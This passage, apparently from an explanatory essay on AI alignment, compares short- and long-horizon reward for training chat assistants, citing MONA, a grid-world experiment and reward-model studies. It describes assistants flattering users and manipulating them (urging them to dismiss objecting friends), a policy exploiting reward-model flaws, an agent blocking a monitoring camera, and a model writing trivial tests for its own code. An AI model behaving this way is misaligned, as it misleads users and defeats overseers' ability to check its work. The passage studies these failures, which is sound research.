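MONA also doesn't prevent an assistant from flattering its judge within a single reply, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. A short horizon is therefore safer only if the judge is harder to please than the user. If the user supplies the approval, training can reward flattery at every turn, which is enough to produce much of the capitulation described earlier.

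Suppose a user is about to put their savings into a weak business plan. The next table shows invented ratings out of 5 for three replies, depending on when the user rates them.

| Reply | Immediately | At the end of the conversation | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the plan | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Points out the main flaw | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Warns that friends who object are probably jealous | 2 | 5 | 1 |

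Immediate ratings favour praise, while ratings at the end of the conversation favour the warning about friends, which seems odd at first but makes the user more receptive to later encouragement. An assistant would learn to give that warning only if it were trained over a long horizon. Ratings collected a year later favour the honest reply, but few developers can wait that long, and by then many other things will have affected the user's opinion. An independent overseer who knew enough to spot the flaw in the plan could reject both bad replies immediately.

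Training with a short horizon also fails to reward useful preparation. Suh and colleagues compared their assistants with one trained on single replies to real conversation histories, which had no incentive to ask questions that would help later. But the assistants trained over several turns consistently matched or beat the single-reply assistant only when the simulated user had learned from real messages.

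Training over whole conversations also doesn't fix a flawed reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that a policy trained this way exploited some of the same weaknesses in its reward model as one trained on single replies, such as higher scores for stacking several questions together. The reward for a conversation was the average score of the policy's replies, so the same flawed reward model scored every turn.

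A compromise is to count the rewards from the next few turns and use the overseer's forecast for everything after that. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in a small grid world where a program had to push one box into a hole but could get extra reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two boxes. When the forecasts were noisy, the program often failed at the task if the horizon (the number of steps whose rewards were counted) was very short, and it blocked the camera if the horizon was long, but some horizons in between worked well. In conversation, a horizon of one or two later turns would still reward most clarifying questions. It would not rule out manipulation, though, since the model that wrote trivial tests for its own program needed only two steps.
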